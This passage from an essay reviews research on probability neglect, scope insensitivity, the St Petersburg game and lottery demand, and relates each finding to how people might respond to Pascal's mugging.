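A related finding has held up better. Earlier researchers found that people who learn that a technology is riskier also judge it less beneficial, and people who learn that it has greater benefits judge it less risky. One explanation is that people base both judgments on their overall feeling about the technology. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (Efendic, 2021) replicated the pattern in two large studies. This supports the view that feelings influence judgments of risk, but participants estimated the risks themselves, so it doesn't show that people ignore odds they have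 been told.

### Fear, or the difference between money and things

The shock is more frightening than the $20 penalty, but it also isn't an amount of money. Anyone can work out that 1% of $20 is 20 cents, whereas 1% of a shock has no obvious price. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, consider why a $20 item can be worth both more and less than $20. If people struggle to combine a probability with something without a number, they might pay too much to avoid a small chance of a shock and too little to avoid a large one, even if the thought of it didn't frighten them.

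To rule this out, an experiment has to keep the outcome the same and change only how frightening it sounds. In 2008, Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked Harvard law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read only that the disease was cancer, while others read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Students chose from seven amounts between $0 and "$800 or more".

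| Cancer risk | Plain description: median (mean) | Gruesome description: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 ($241) | $100 ($250) |
| 1 in a million | $25 ($59) | $200 ($212) |

With the plain description, students would pay about four times as much on average to remove the larger risk, which was ten times as likely, as to remove the smaller one. With the gruesome description, the two amounts did not differ significantly. The gruesome description greatly increased what students would pay to remove the smaller risk but had almost no effect on what they would pay to remove the larger one.

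The difference between money and things can't explain this result, because both descriptions are of cancer, not an amount of money. Nor can it be fully explained by students learning from the gruesome wording that the disease was worse than they had thought, because that should have raised the price at both levels of risk. However, each group had only 13 to 20 students, and none of them had to pay. An earlier version at the University of Chicago, also small, produced medians of $25 and $100 at the two levels of risk with the plain description, and $100 at both with the gruesome one.

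Zeckhauser and Sunstein also asked the Harvard students how much money they would demand to accept a real shock, using a procedure that rewarded honest answers. For a shock that day, the median was $50 whether the chance was 1% or 100%. This supports probability neglect less clearly than Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest, because the two groups had only 23 and 12 students and a few demanded enormous sums, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. When the shock was a year away, the median was $50 for the 1% chance and $100 for the certain shock.

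Anger may have a similar effect to fear. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe a 1998 study by Sandman and colleagues in which people responded the same way to a 1-in-100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a 1-in-a-million risk. The probability did make a difference when the risk came from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally into basements. But people who are angry about nuclear waste may object to somebody else exposing them to any danger at all. That objection is much the same at either probability, so a person could respond equally to both without misjudging the risk.

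People can also be insensitive to probability without any strong emotion. Sunstein cites a survey on road injuries in which people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the first reduction is three times as large. He suggests that both numbers seem small to people. A lack of comparison can't be the cause, because people saw both figures. Strong feelings seem to worsen an existing difficulty with small probabilities.

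### From private fear to public demand

Sunstein was mainly concerned with law. He argued that when a vivid danger frightens people, they demand that the government act, and officials may respond with expensive rules against risks that are very unlikely to harm anyone. Politicians and campaigners can encourage this by describing the worst case without giving its probability.

One example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where residents blamed illnesses on buried chemical waste. Zeckhauser and Sunstein write that the health department's published studies, which showed little evidence of harm, did not calm people and seemed to frighten some of them more. The episode contributed to a national programme to clean up waste sites. Zeckhauser and Sunstein also mention the summer of 2001, when news of shark attacks led to new legislation in Florida, although there was no reliable evidence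 that attacks had increased.

These cases are weaker evidence than the experiments, because nobody knows what probabilities the public had in mind. Vivid examples make an event easier to remember, and people often judge easily remembered events to be more common. A swimmer who believes that shark attacks are common has misjudged the probability rather than ignored it. Similarly, a Love Canal resident who distrusted the health department had a reason to reject its figures. Zeckhauser and Sunstein also acknowledge that a precaution may look excessive only because the disaster did not happen.

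Sunstein thinks a government measure that does little except reassure people may still be worth its cost, because fear is unpleasant in itself and can lead people to take wasteful precautions. He also accepts that an individual may sensibly treat a very small risk as zero, but he holds regulators to a different standard. A 1-in-500,000 risk is hardly worth one person's attention, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will be harmed.

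### Why some people panic and others shrug

Sunstein also applies "probability neglect" to people who sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe" and ignore the ones they consider safe. He calls the ignored risks "off-screen" and says a risk can suddenly come "on-screen" and change people's behaviour even if it is hardly any larger than before.

The severity of the outcome doesn't determine whether people ignore a small risk or overpay to avoid it. In one study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people who learned that their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million, said they would not wear a seatbelt. Yet some people pay a lot to avoid dying in a plane, which is just as bad as dying in a car. The size of the probability doesn't fully determine the response either. Sunstein interprets McClelland and colleagues' insurance experiment as showing that people ignore risks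 below a threshold and overpay to avoid those above it. But some participants ignored a 1% chance while others overpaid, so any threshold must differ from person to person.

The most important factor seems to be whether something has made the person picture the event. Sunstein notes that more people buy earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, and that fewer do as memories fade. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, an article in The New Republic, he writes that people are much more likely to protect themselves if somebody reminds them of cases where things went wrong. Studies have also found that people become more concerned about an unlikely danger after discussing it, even when most of the discussion consists of credible assurances that the risk is tiny.

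Noticing the cost of a precaution has the opposite effect. Sunstein cites a study in which frequent flyers were willing to give up less money and time than other people to reduce a small risk of an air disaster, presumably because they would bear the cost many times. These findings show how circumstances affect people's reactions, but they don't explain why two people in the same laboratory, facing the same loss at the same odds, react so differently.

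### What a frightening mugger could exploit

Probability neglect makes people easier to exploit with a frightening mugging. The mugger threatens something horrible, which his victim then pictures, and asks for only five dollars, which the victim will hardly miss. The Harvard students who read the gruesome description would pay a median of $200 to remove a 1-in-a-million risk of cancer. Even if they reduced that amount in strict proportion to the risk, they would pay five dollars to remove a risk of 1 in 40 million. If they neglected probability, they would pay five dollars to remove a much smaller risk.

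People have no reason to pay to avoid something they consider impossible, so they must stop paying at some point between one in a million and zero. That point is unknown, and these experiments did not test odds anywhere near the 1 in 10 quadrillion in Bostrom's dialogue. The experiments also give more reason to worry about threats than about offers. Yudkowsky's mugger relies on fear, and the shock and arsenic experiments provide some evidence that fear makes people ignore probability. Bostrom's mugger promises extra days of happiness, and the closest experiment, with the kiss, failed to replicate.

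If fear makes people ignore probability, anyone who refuses a frightening mugger must either not be afraid or have a reason other than the low probability. The lack of fear is a problem for thought experiments, because people usually read them in safety. A reader who calmly refuses Yudkowsky's mugger might pay a menacing stranger on a dark street, even if they gave both threats the same tiny probability.

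A mugger would probably do better to describe the death of one child in detail than to add another arrow to 3↑↑↑↑3. The extra arrow makes the expected loss incomparably larger, but it doesn't make the threat any easier to picture.

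## How people value very large numbers of lives

Yudkowsky's mugger assumes that a threat becomes worse in proportion to the number of people it would kill. If a person cares barely more about 10²⁷ deaths than about a million, the mugger gains little by threatening the larger number. Researchers have studied this pattern, called scope insensitivity, for decades, though mostly with thousands or hundreds of thousands of lives.

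### Birds in oil ponds

The best-known experiment followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Exxon expected government trustees to estimate the damage using contingent valuation, which means surveying people about what they would pay for something with no market price. Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to investigate the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues tested whether people would pay more to prevent more harm.

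Shoppers at two malls in Atlanta read about ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were dying. A proposed regulation would force owners to cover the ponds with wire netting. Each shopper read that the nets would save either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, then stated the most their household would agree to pay annually in higher prices.

| Birds saved each year | Mean payment | Median payment | Answers analysed |
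|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 281 |

The differences were not statistically significant. Individual answers varied so much that the averages are imprecise, but saving a hundred times as many birds probably did not raise the true average by much more than half.

Desvousges and colleagues excluded 29% of the answers, including any above a quarter of the household's income. Excluding large answers could have hidden some sensitivity to the number of birds. A person who valued every bird equally and would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds would pay $8,000 to save 200,000, and the researchers might well have discarded that answer. But they removed only 49 answers for being too large, and the median, which a few large answers barely affect, was $25 in all three groups.

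The questionnaire's wording is a more serious problem, because it also described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million birds that used the migration route. All three amounts were small to anyone who judged by the share. Hanemann later repeated the study with either 1% or 10% of the birds at stake, and people offered considerably more to save the larger share.

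Some shoppers may also have guessed what the programme would cost instead of stating what it was worth to them. While developing the survey, Desvousges and colleagues noticed many people doing this and changed the wording to discourage it. Anyone who still guessed the cost had no reason to give a higher figure for 200,000 birds, because a net costs the same however many birds it saves.

### Refugees and diseases

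In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) tested whether people value saving the same number of lives less when more lives are at risk. They called this psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses. A lamp that visibly brightens a dark room makes little difference in sunlight.

In one experiment, 162 students imagined that a small country could send a water-purification plane to a camp for Rwandan refugees. The plane would keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day, whatever the camp's size. It would meet 45% of the sick people's need for clean water in a camp of 11,000 refugees, but only 2% in a camp of 250,000. On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated the benefit at 6.46 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They chose to send the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large camps 59% of the time.

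These figures leave out the 17% of students who wrongly thought the plane would save substantially more people in the small camps. They include the 23% who thought it would save more in the large camps, a mistake that should have made the large camps look better.

The students marked down the large camps just as much when 93% of the need for clean water was already covered as when only 5% was. If they had been worried about riots or the spread of disease in a crowded camp, they should have been most reluctant to send the plane to a large camp with almost no clean water.

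The experiment also varied the probability of success. In half the scenarios, the plane's equipment had only a 60% chance of working, which cut the expected number of lives saved by 40%. The average rating fell only from 5.67 to 5.33, and the share of decisions to send the plane fell from 78% to 74%. The size of the camp affected the students far more than this probability did, even though it made no difference to how many people the plane would save.

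In another experiment, 165 students imagined chairing a charitable foundation. For each of three diseases, which killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year, they stated the minimum number of lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. 65% of the students set higher minimums for the deadlier diseases. Their median minimum rose from 9,000 lives for the least deadly disease to 60,000 and then 100,000 for the others. Among the 28% who set the same minimum for every disease, the median was 100 lives.

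Part of this pattern may be reasonable. A student who read that a disease kills 290,000 people a year may have expected a good treatment to save many of them, and set the requirement high enough to exclude poor treatments. That requirement would reflect what the student thought medicine could achieve, not how much they valued a life. The refugee experiment is stronger evidence of how students valued lives, because they knew what the plane could do.

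### Why larger numbers count for so little

One possible explanation is that people value a single mental image. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade suggested that someone who reads about the ponds pictures a typical incident, such as an exhausted bird soaked in oil, and decides how much to pay based on how the image makes them feel. Since 2,000 birds and 200,000 birds bring the same picture to mind, they lead to the same payment. This would explain why the results were flat even at numbers that shoppers could easily understand, but not why students cared about the size of the refugee camps.

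Alternatively, people may respond to numbers but give each additional death less weight than the one before. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe experiments by Summers, Slovic and others in which people judged the magnitude of wars from their death tolls. Perceived magnitude rose roughly as the death toll raised to the power 0.32, so a war with ten times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large. When people saw the same losses in the more manageable form of deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, making perceived magnitude almost exactly proportional to the losses.

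This flattening response can also produce the preference for small camps. Suppose how bad a disaster feels is proportional to the logarithm of its death toll. Cutting the deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 then reduces that feeling about 68 times as much as cutting them from 99,000 to 98,000, although both save 1,000 people. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) argues that this makes people's values incoherent, because they protect a life vigorously when it is the only one at risk but value it much less when many others are in danger.

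People may instead judge directly by the proportion saved. In the refugee experiment's large camps, the plane raised the share of need covered either from 5% to 7% or from 93% to 95%. Someone who judged by proportion should rate these equally, since both are increases of two percentage points. Someone whose response flattens as deaths increase should prefer the second, because it brings the death toll close to zero. Students gave slightly higher ratings when most of the need was already covered (5.73 against 5.27 across all the camps), but they were no more likely to send the plane. Judging by proportion therefore seems to explain most of the difference between camps, and a flattening response some of it.

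People who prefer to save a large proportion of those at risk may still be vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. If Yudkowsky's mugger is telling the truth, paying him would save everyone he threatens to kill. Someone who judges by proportion might find paying him more appealing than giving to a charity that can help only 2% of the people who need it.

Compassion may also stop growing as the number of victims rises. *Psychic Numbing and Genocide* (Slovic, 2006) argues that people who would make great efforts to rescue one person often become indifferent when that person is one of many. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* describes some research in which compassion levels off quickly and other research in which it falls. If compassion falls, a mugger could weaken his threat by adding more victims.

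The flattening may come from the death tolls people have encountered. An article from the British Academy describes a model in which people judge a disaster by comparing it with others they know of. Most fatal events kill very few people, so a disaster with 50 deaths is worse than most that a person can remember. One with 5,000 deaths is worse than nearly all of them, so one with 500,000 can seem only a little worse. The model predicts that people in countries with different histories of disaster will respond differently to the same death toll. If people respond only to how a disaster ranks among those they know, every death toll above the largest they can recall should affect them equally, including the mugger's number, which is far larger.

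Some people also misunderstand how large the numbers are. Landy and colleagues asked adults to mark large numbers on a line. On a line from one thousand to one billion, one million belongs about a thousandth of the way along. Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* reports that about half of the participants did well, but roughly 35% treated thousands, millions and billions as evenly spaced. They put a million about halfway along the line, as though a billion were only about twice as large. The samples were fairly small. This confusion can't explain the bird study, whose largest number was 200,000, but it could make a promise of a trillion lives seem little better than one of a billion.

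### Comparing options side by side

People become more sensitive to numbers when they can compare them directly. After setting their minimum requirements, the students in Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' disease experiment ranked three treatments side by side. The first would save 10,000 of the 15,000 people who died each year, the second 15,000 of 160,000, and the third 20,000 of 290,000. More than 60% of the students ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only about 16% by the proportion. The percentages reported for this task add up to about 110, so the 60% may be too high, but the researchers say that a majority ranked by the number of lives saved.

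A likely reason is that a number is hard to judge without something to compare it to. A person who reads only that a treatment saves 20,000 people has no obvious way to tell whether that is a lot, and knowing how many people the disease affects gives them a scale. A person who sees 10,000 and 20,000 together can tell that one is twice the other. People had the same difficulty judging single probabilities in Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman's chemical-plant study.

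Another difference was that students were told how many lives each treatment would save in the ranking task, but only how many people the disease killed in the earlier one. Part of the improvement may have come from drawing attention to the lives saved.

Comparison doesn't completely remove the insensitivity. In another experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, 54 students evaluated programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees, in either a small camp or a large one. When asked directly which was better, about 44% chose saving lives in the smaller camp, although nearly all of them had just said that both programmes would save the same number. Another 42% had no preference. Even these students had tended to favour the small camp earlier, when they compared each refugee programme with an unrelated transport or employment scheme, but this result comes from only 22 people and falls just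 short of conventional statistical significance.

Bostrom's mugger makes Pascal several promises in succession, so Pascal can compare each with the one before. This should help him notice that a later promise is larger, but it doesn't determine how much more he should be willing to give up for it.

### The economists' reply

Economists who design these surveys accept that some surveys produce insensitive answers, but dispute that people are generally insensitive to numbers. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, traces the idea to Kahneman's claim in the 1980s that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in the lakes of Muskoka, a small part of the province. Carson estimated the amounts from Kahneman's graph and found that people would pay about 50% more for all the lakes. Kahneman had not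 published a statistical test of the difference.

Kahneman had also argued that earlier surveys missed the problem because the same people valued both the smaller and the larger benefit. Carson therefore looked for studies that asked separate groups about each benefit, and found over 30 tests. Of 22 studies in his review that examined the question, four found no sensitivity to scope and two had mixed results. Two large face-to-face surveys, one about toxic deposits off Los Angeles and the other about a conservation zone in Australia, gave especially clear results: people would pay almost twice as much for the larger benefit as for the smaller one.

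A poorly designed survey can make sensible people look insensitive to the size of a benefit. Carson gives the example of a habitat that shelters five endangered species. One group reads that buying the habitat will protect all five, and another reads that it will protect two. People in the second group may realise that the purchase will also protect the other three, and offer as much as the first group. People may also offer the same amount for a large programme as for a small one because they think the large one is less likely to succeed, even if they value its benefit much more.

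Critics answer that some increase is not enough. The economist Peter Diamond proposed tests of whether the increase is as large as economic theory requires. Carson objects that such tests depend on strong extra assumptions, and that the usual theory predicts only that people will pay more for more of something they want. Other critics, Kahneman and Knetsch, argued that people are buying the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, which they can get from a small programme as easily as from a large one. Carson replies that people's motives matter little to an economist as long as they would really pay.

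The two sides disagree less than it seems on the question that matters for the mugging. Carson's evidence shows that larger benefits often count for more, so it is wrong to say that people ignore numbers. But the mugger's argument works only if value keeps rising almost in proportion to the number of lives. If people would pay 50% more for a benefit that covers a whole province than for one that covers a small part of it, they would pass Carson's test, but the increase would still be far too small for the mugger's argument to work.

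### Near-extinction and extinction

Human extinction is the largest loss of life people can consider without imagining extra populations. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Schubert (2018) explains in the talk *Psychology of existential risk* that Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because extinction would also destroy humanity's future.

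In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a slightly modified version of Parfit's prediction on 2,507 British students and members of the British and American public. Participants thought humanity needs to prevent extinction, but did not consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly causes extinction. Schubert and colleagues concluded that an important reason is that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and think less about the long-term consequences.

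In a world of 8 billion people, Parfit's first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills another 80 million. Someone who counts every immediate death equally will find the difference between peace and the first war 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. Participants who judged the first difference larger may have counted the deaths accurately but left out people who do not yet exist, which is different from being insensitive to the number of deaths.

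But participants did find extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future. So people can give great weight to lost future lives when a description draws attention to them. However, a utopia would have better lives as well as many of them, so the result doesn't show that people would respond the same way to numbers alone.

This is a serious obstacle for a mugger like Balfour's, who appeals to humanity's long-term future. His victims may refuse because they don't count future people, even if they would care a great deal about the same number of people alive today.

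### Logarithms and ceilings

Suppose someone values saving N lives at log₁₀(1 + N), where adding 1 makes the value of saving nobody zero. Saving a million lives is then worth about 6. Saving a trillion, which is a million times as many, is worth about 12, only twice as much.

A person who valued happy days in this way would turn down Bostrom's mugger. He offers 10¹⁸ days, worth about 18, for a wallet worth one day, or about 0.3. At a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the offer is worth only 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Even if the person overweighted the probability according to Goyal and Miyapuram's curve, which treats 1 in 10 quadrillion as about 1 in 900,000, the offer would be worth only 0.00002.

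Yet this person, like someone who values lives at √N, can still lose their money to a larger promise. If the probability is p and the payment costs c on the same scale of value, they will pay whenever

p × log₁₀(1 + N) > c, which means N > 10^(c/p) − 1.

For any fixed probability above zero, some finite number of lives, N, is large enough to outweigh losing five dollars. Suppose losing the money counts as a loss of c = 0.001 and the probability p is 1 in 10 quadrillion. Then c/p is 10¹³, so the mugger must promise more lives than a 1 followed by ten trillion zeros. He could never write that number out in full, but he can write a larger one in Yudkowsky's notation as 3↑↑5, an exponential tower of five threes.

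Bounded value removes this possibility. If value has a ceiling of B, the offer fails whenever p × B is less than c, whatever number the mugger names. One formula with such a ceiling is BN/(B + N), which counts small numbers of lives almost fully and approaches B as N grows. With a ceiling of one million and a cost of 0.001, the mugger fails at every probability below one in a billion, but a large enough promise will succeed at any probability above that.

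The table compares these rules with full proportionality and with the 0.32 exponent from the judgments of wars. The last column again uses a cost of 0.001 and a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion.

| Value of saving N lives | Increase from 2,000 to 200,000 lives | Increase from a million to a trillion lives | Lives the mugger must promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 100 times | 1 million times | More than 10¹³ |
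| N raised to the power 0.32 | 4.4 times | 83 times | More than about 4 × 10⁴⁰ |
| log₁₀(1 + N) | 1.6 times | 2 times | About 10 to the power 10¹³ |
| BN/(B + N), with a ceiling of one million | 84 times | 2 times | No number is enough |

The experiments are strong evidence against the first row as a description of how people respond. They can also help distinguish particular curves if researchers choose the right numbers of lives. Under both the logarithm and the ceiling of one million, a trillion lives have twice the value of a million, so an experiment comparing those two numbers could not separate the curves. Between 2,000 and 200,000 lives, however, the value rises by 60% under the logarithm and 84-fold under the ceiling.

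The bird study used exactly those numbers, and the average payment rose by 10%. If payments for birds reflected value in the same way, this result would be strong evidence against a ceiling of one million. But it would fit a ceiling of 100, which predicts an increase of about 5%, at least as well as it fits the logarithm. The result would also make sense if people pictured one dying bird and ignored the number.

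People can't pay more than they have. A person might value 200,000 birds a hundred times as much as 2,000 and still be unable to pay a hundred times as much. The mugging avoids this problem because the price stays at five dollars while the promised benefit grows. The refugee experiment is closer to the mugging in this respect, since students decided whether to send the same plane at much the same cost. But the number of lives saved also stayed constant, so the experiment can't show how much value rises when that number increases.

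No amount of data on finite numbers of lives could show whether a person's values have a ceiling. One person might value N lives at log₁₀(1 + N) without limit, while another does the same up to a quadrillion lives but gives no value to any beyond that. They would answer every question about a quadrillion lives or fewer identically, but only the first would ever accept Bostrom's odds. Researchers could ask about larger numbers, but the ceiling might be higher still, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ lives.

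Researchers could learn more by showing people how much larger one number is than the other and asking them to reconsider. People who had lost track of the zeros may change their answer, but those who believe that value has a limit should give the same answer, whether or not that belief is correct.

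## How people price tiny chances of huge prizes

How people combine a probability with a payoff is easiest to study when the payoff is money, because researchers can compare what someone would pay for a gamble with its expected value. People offer very little for a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected value, but millions buy lottery tickets that cost far more than their expected value.

### The St Petersburg game

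The coin-tossing game is known as the St Petersburg game, after the city whose academy published Daniel Bernoulli's analysis of it in 1738. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. In one common version, heads on the first toss pays $1, and the prize doubles with every tails before the first heads. Heads on the second toss therefore pays $2, on the third $4, and so on without limit. The expected value is

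½ × $1 + ¼ × $2 + ⅛ × $4 + … = $0.50 + $0.50 + $0.50 + …

Each further toss is half as likely to happen and pays twice as much, so every possible ending adds another 50 cents to the game's expected value. The number of possible endings is unlimited, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who went by expected value would give everything they own to play once.

Nearly all of this value comes from very unlikely prizes. The prizes below $1 million add only $10 to the total. To win more than $1 million, a player must toss 20 tails in a row, which has a chance of about one in a million. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) discusses the game alongside Pascal's mugging as a case where ranking options by expected value leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. The game has an advantage for researchers because the coin fixes the odds, so players don't have to take a stranger's word for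 them.

### What people pay to play

Bernoulli thought that any reasonable man would gladly sell his chance in the St. Petersburg game for twenty ducats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* discusses a more recent intuition that it would be foolish to pay more than $25 to play. When researchers asked people for actual bids, they were much lower.

Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, ran the St. Petersburg game for real money with 20 students at Duke University. A week beforehand, they gave each student $5 or $10 so that the money would feel like the student's own. Each student then stated a bid. If it was higher than a randomly drawn price, the student paid that price and played; otherwise, the student did not play. The median bid was $1.75. Another 220 people, mostly online volunteers, said they would pay a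 median of $1.50 for a hypothetical game.

The hypothetical bids ranged from nothing to $50,000, but about half were $1 or less. The game always pays at least $1, so these people were unwilling to risk losing even a cent. About 18% bid less than $1, so they would turn down a certain profit. Some of them may have disliked gambling on principle, misunderstood the game, or named a price they considered a bargain instead of the most they would pay. The most a typical person would pay may therefore be somewhat higher than the median bid, though hardly as high as $25.

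No one can credibly offer unlimited prizes, so Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008), in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, tested games with a limited number of tosses. They offered 30 people at the University of Magdeburg nine games, whose limits ranged from one to nine tosses. Heads on the first toss paid €2, the prize doubled with each further toss needed to get heads, and a player who never tossed heads won nothing. Each game cost 25 cents less than its expected value. Participants used their own money, and the researchers carried out one of each person's nine decisions, chosen at random.

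| Maximum tosses | Price | Largest prize | Chance of making a profit | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.75 | €2 | 50% | 87% |
| 2 | €1.75 | €4 | 75% | 87% |
| 3 | €2.75 | €8 | 38% | 80% |
| 4 | €3.75 | €16 | 44% | 63% |
| 5 | €4.75 | €32 | 22% | 53% |
| 6 | €5.75 | €64 | 23% | 43% |
| 7 | €6.75 | €128 | 24% | 27% |
| 8 | €7.75 | €256 | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | €8.75 | €512 | 12% | 17% |

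Someone who went by expected value would have accepted all nine games, but 26 of the 30 participants turned down at least one. People became less willing to play as more of the expected value came from unlikely prizes. Acceptance fell from 53% to 20% across the games with five to eight tosses, even though the chance of making a profit is almost the same in those games, so that chance alone doesn't explain their choices.

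### Why the bids are so low

Bernoulli's explanation was that each extra dollar matters less to people the more they have. If the value of wealth rises with its logarithm, the game is worth only a finite amount. But the predicted price is still too high. Someone with $1,000 who valued money this way should pay about $6 for Hayden and Platt's game, four times the median hypothetical bid.

Hayden and Platt also tested this explanation by varying the smallest prize from one cent to $4. Bids stayed proportional to the smallest prize. If large prizes lost some of their value, people should have bid more relative to the smallest prize when all the prizes were small. The mathematician Karl Menger raised a more general objection in 1934. If the prizes grow fast enough, the game regains its infinite value for anyone whose valuation of money has no upper limit, but people presumably still wouldn't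 pay much to play. A mugger who keeps raising his promise also takes advantage of a valuation with no upper limit.

Another explanation is that no bank could pay the largest prizes. Cox and colleagues calculate that if prizes start at $2 and the bank can pay at most about $33.6 million, the expected value is only $26. This makes it reasonable to refuse to pay hundreds of dollars, but it doesn't explain bids of $1.50. Hayden and Platt asked people about games with a stated maximum prize, which ranged from $8 to $32,768. The expected value rose with the maximum, from $2.50 to $8.50, but the median bid was always $1.50 or $2. Almost anyone could pay out an $8 prize, so people who bid so little for the game with the $8 maximum had some other reason.

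People may also treat long runs of tails as impossible. The eighteenth-century mathematician D'Alembert thought probabilities below 1 in 10,000 were essentially zero, and Nicolaus Bernoulli put the limit at 1 in 100,000. The historian Edward Gibbon objected that nobody would feel entirely at ease if 10,000 people drew lots to decide which of them would die.

These thresholds are too low to explain the bids. A person who ignored every ending with a probability below 1 in 10,000 would still count the first 13, worth 50 cents each, and would pay up to $6.50. With Nicolaus Bernoulli's limit, they would pay up to $8. To arrive at $1.50 this way, a person would have to ignore every ending after the third, including the fourth, which has a 1 in 16 chance that few people would call negligible.

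Some evidence nonetheless favours this explanation. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, concluded from his experiments that people neglect events with small probabilities when they value the game. A later experiment, which turned the prizes into losses, gave the opposite result. Fifteen students at a German university were offered payments equal to the expected loss, such as €9 for playing a game of up to nine tosses that could cost them as much as €512. Students who ignored the longest runs should have found the games more attractive as the maximum number of tosses rose, because the payment rose and the worst losses seemed impossible. Instead, more students refused. The result was the same when fifty other students made similar choices about minutes of waiting in a laboratory.

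This is good evidence that people don't generally ignore chances of around 1 in 500 when they might lose a lot. But 1 in 500 is much larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, and someone who takes a 1 in 500 chance seriously might still ignore a 1 in a million chance.

Hayden and Platt favoured an explanation based on the median outcome, the amount that a player is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Half of all games pay $1 and the other half pay $2 or more, so the median is between $1 and $2. Mathematicians conventionally put it at $1.50, which was also the median hypothetical bid. This explanation also accounts for why bids followed the smallest prize but barely responded to the maximum, since changing the maximum does not affect the median. When Hayden and Platt invited people to explain their bids, 41% of the 254 comments concerned the chance of winning particular amounts.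 Only 3% mentioned the bank's limited funds or a possible trick, and another 3% mentioned the diminishing value of money.

Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989) earlier found support for a similar rule in *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox*. Both experts and novices bid as if the game would end on the second toss, which is when a coin first lands heads on average. In Hayden and Platt's version of the game, people following this rule would bid $2.

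The Magdeburg results are hard to reconcile with the median rule. In every game with two or more tosses, the median prize was €2. People who valued the games at their median would have refused to pay €2.75 for the third game, but 80% accepted it, and just over half paid €4.75 for the fifth. The rule that the game ends on the second toss does a little better, because it predicts people will pay up to €4. But it also predicts a sudden drop in acceptance after the fourth game, whereas acceptance fell gradually.

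The two methods may have led people to think differently. People who must invent a price need a starting point, and a typical outcome is an obvious one. People who see a price can ask whether the game seems worth that much, and may take the price as a hint about the game's value. Hayden and Platt suspected that people combine several strategies rather than look only at the median.

A person following the median rule would never pay for a gamble that usually pays nothing, because its median outcome is nothing. They would refuse the mugger, but they would also never buy a lottery ticket.

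### Why people buy lottery tickets

*What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?* (Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues, 2023) reports that American households spent an average of $679 on lottery tickets in 2019, or $87 billion in total. Most of this went on scratch cards and smaller games. Mega Millions and Powerball, the games most like the mugger's offer, made up 9% of sales. A ticket for either costs $2 and has about a 1-in-300-million chance of winning the jackpot. Its expected value, counting all the prizes, is around 60 cents.

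Ticket sales seem to depend much more on the jackpot than on the odds. Cook and Clotfelter (1991), in *The Peculiar Scale Economies of Lotto*, found that people in states with larger populations buy more lotto tickets per person, even though their odds of winning tend to be worse. Larger states also tend to have larger jackpots, but this did not fully explain the difference. Cook and Clotfelter suggested that players judge their chances by how often *somebody* wins. The chance of at least one winner is about 63% whether a million people each hold a 1-in-a-million ticket or ten million people each hold a 1-in-10-million ticket. Players in the larger state see winners just as often, although each player's chance is a tenth as good.

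The organisers of Powerball and Mega Millions lengthened the odds so that jackpots would grow larger, hoping to increase sales (Combs and Spry, 2025, *The sales effects of Powerball and Mega Millions game redesign*). When nobody wins, the prize money rolls over to the next draw. Lockwood and colleagues report that the average jackpot grew from $37 million in 2010–2011 to $103 million in 2018–2019, while the number of draws it took for someone to win roughly doubled.

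Rollovers are also a natural experiment because they change the jackpot at random while the odds stay the same. Lockwood and colleagues used them to measure how sales respond to the jackpot, and compared this with how sales responded when each game raised its price from $1 to $2. Adding $1 to the expected value of a ticket's jackpot increased sales more than three times as much as cutting the price by $1. Risk-averse buyers would be expected to respond more to the price cut.

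The second prize had no detectable effect on sales. It is usually about $1 million, at odds of about 1 in 12 million, but in California it varies because it also rolls over. If people overweighted every small probability, the second prize should attract them too. Lockwood and colleagues could not fit this pattern with any of three standard weighting curves, including Tversky and Kahneman's. They could fit it with a formula that gives the best possible outcome a fixed bonus, however small its probability. If people gave a mugger's promise the same bonus, he could make the odds as bad as he liked without making the promise less appealing.

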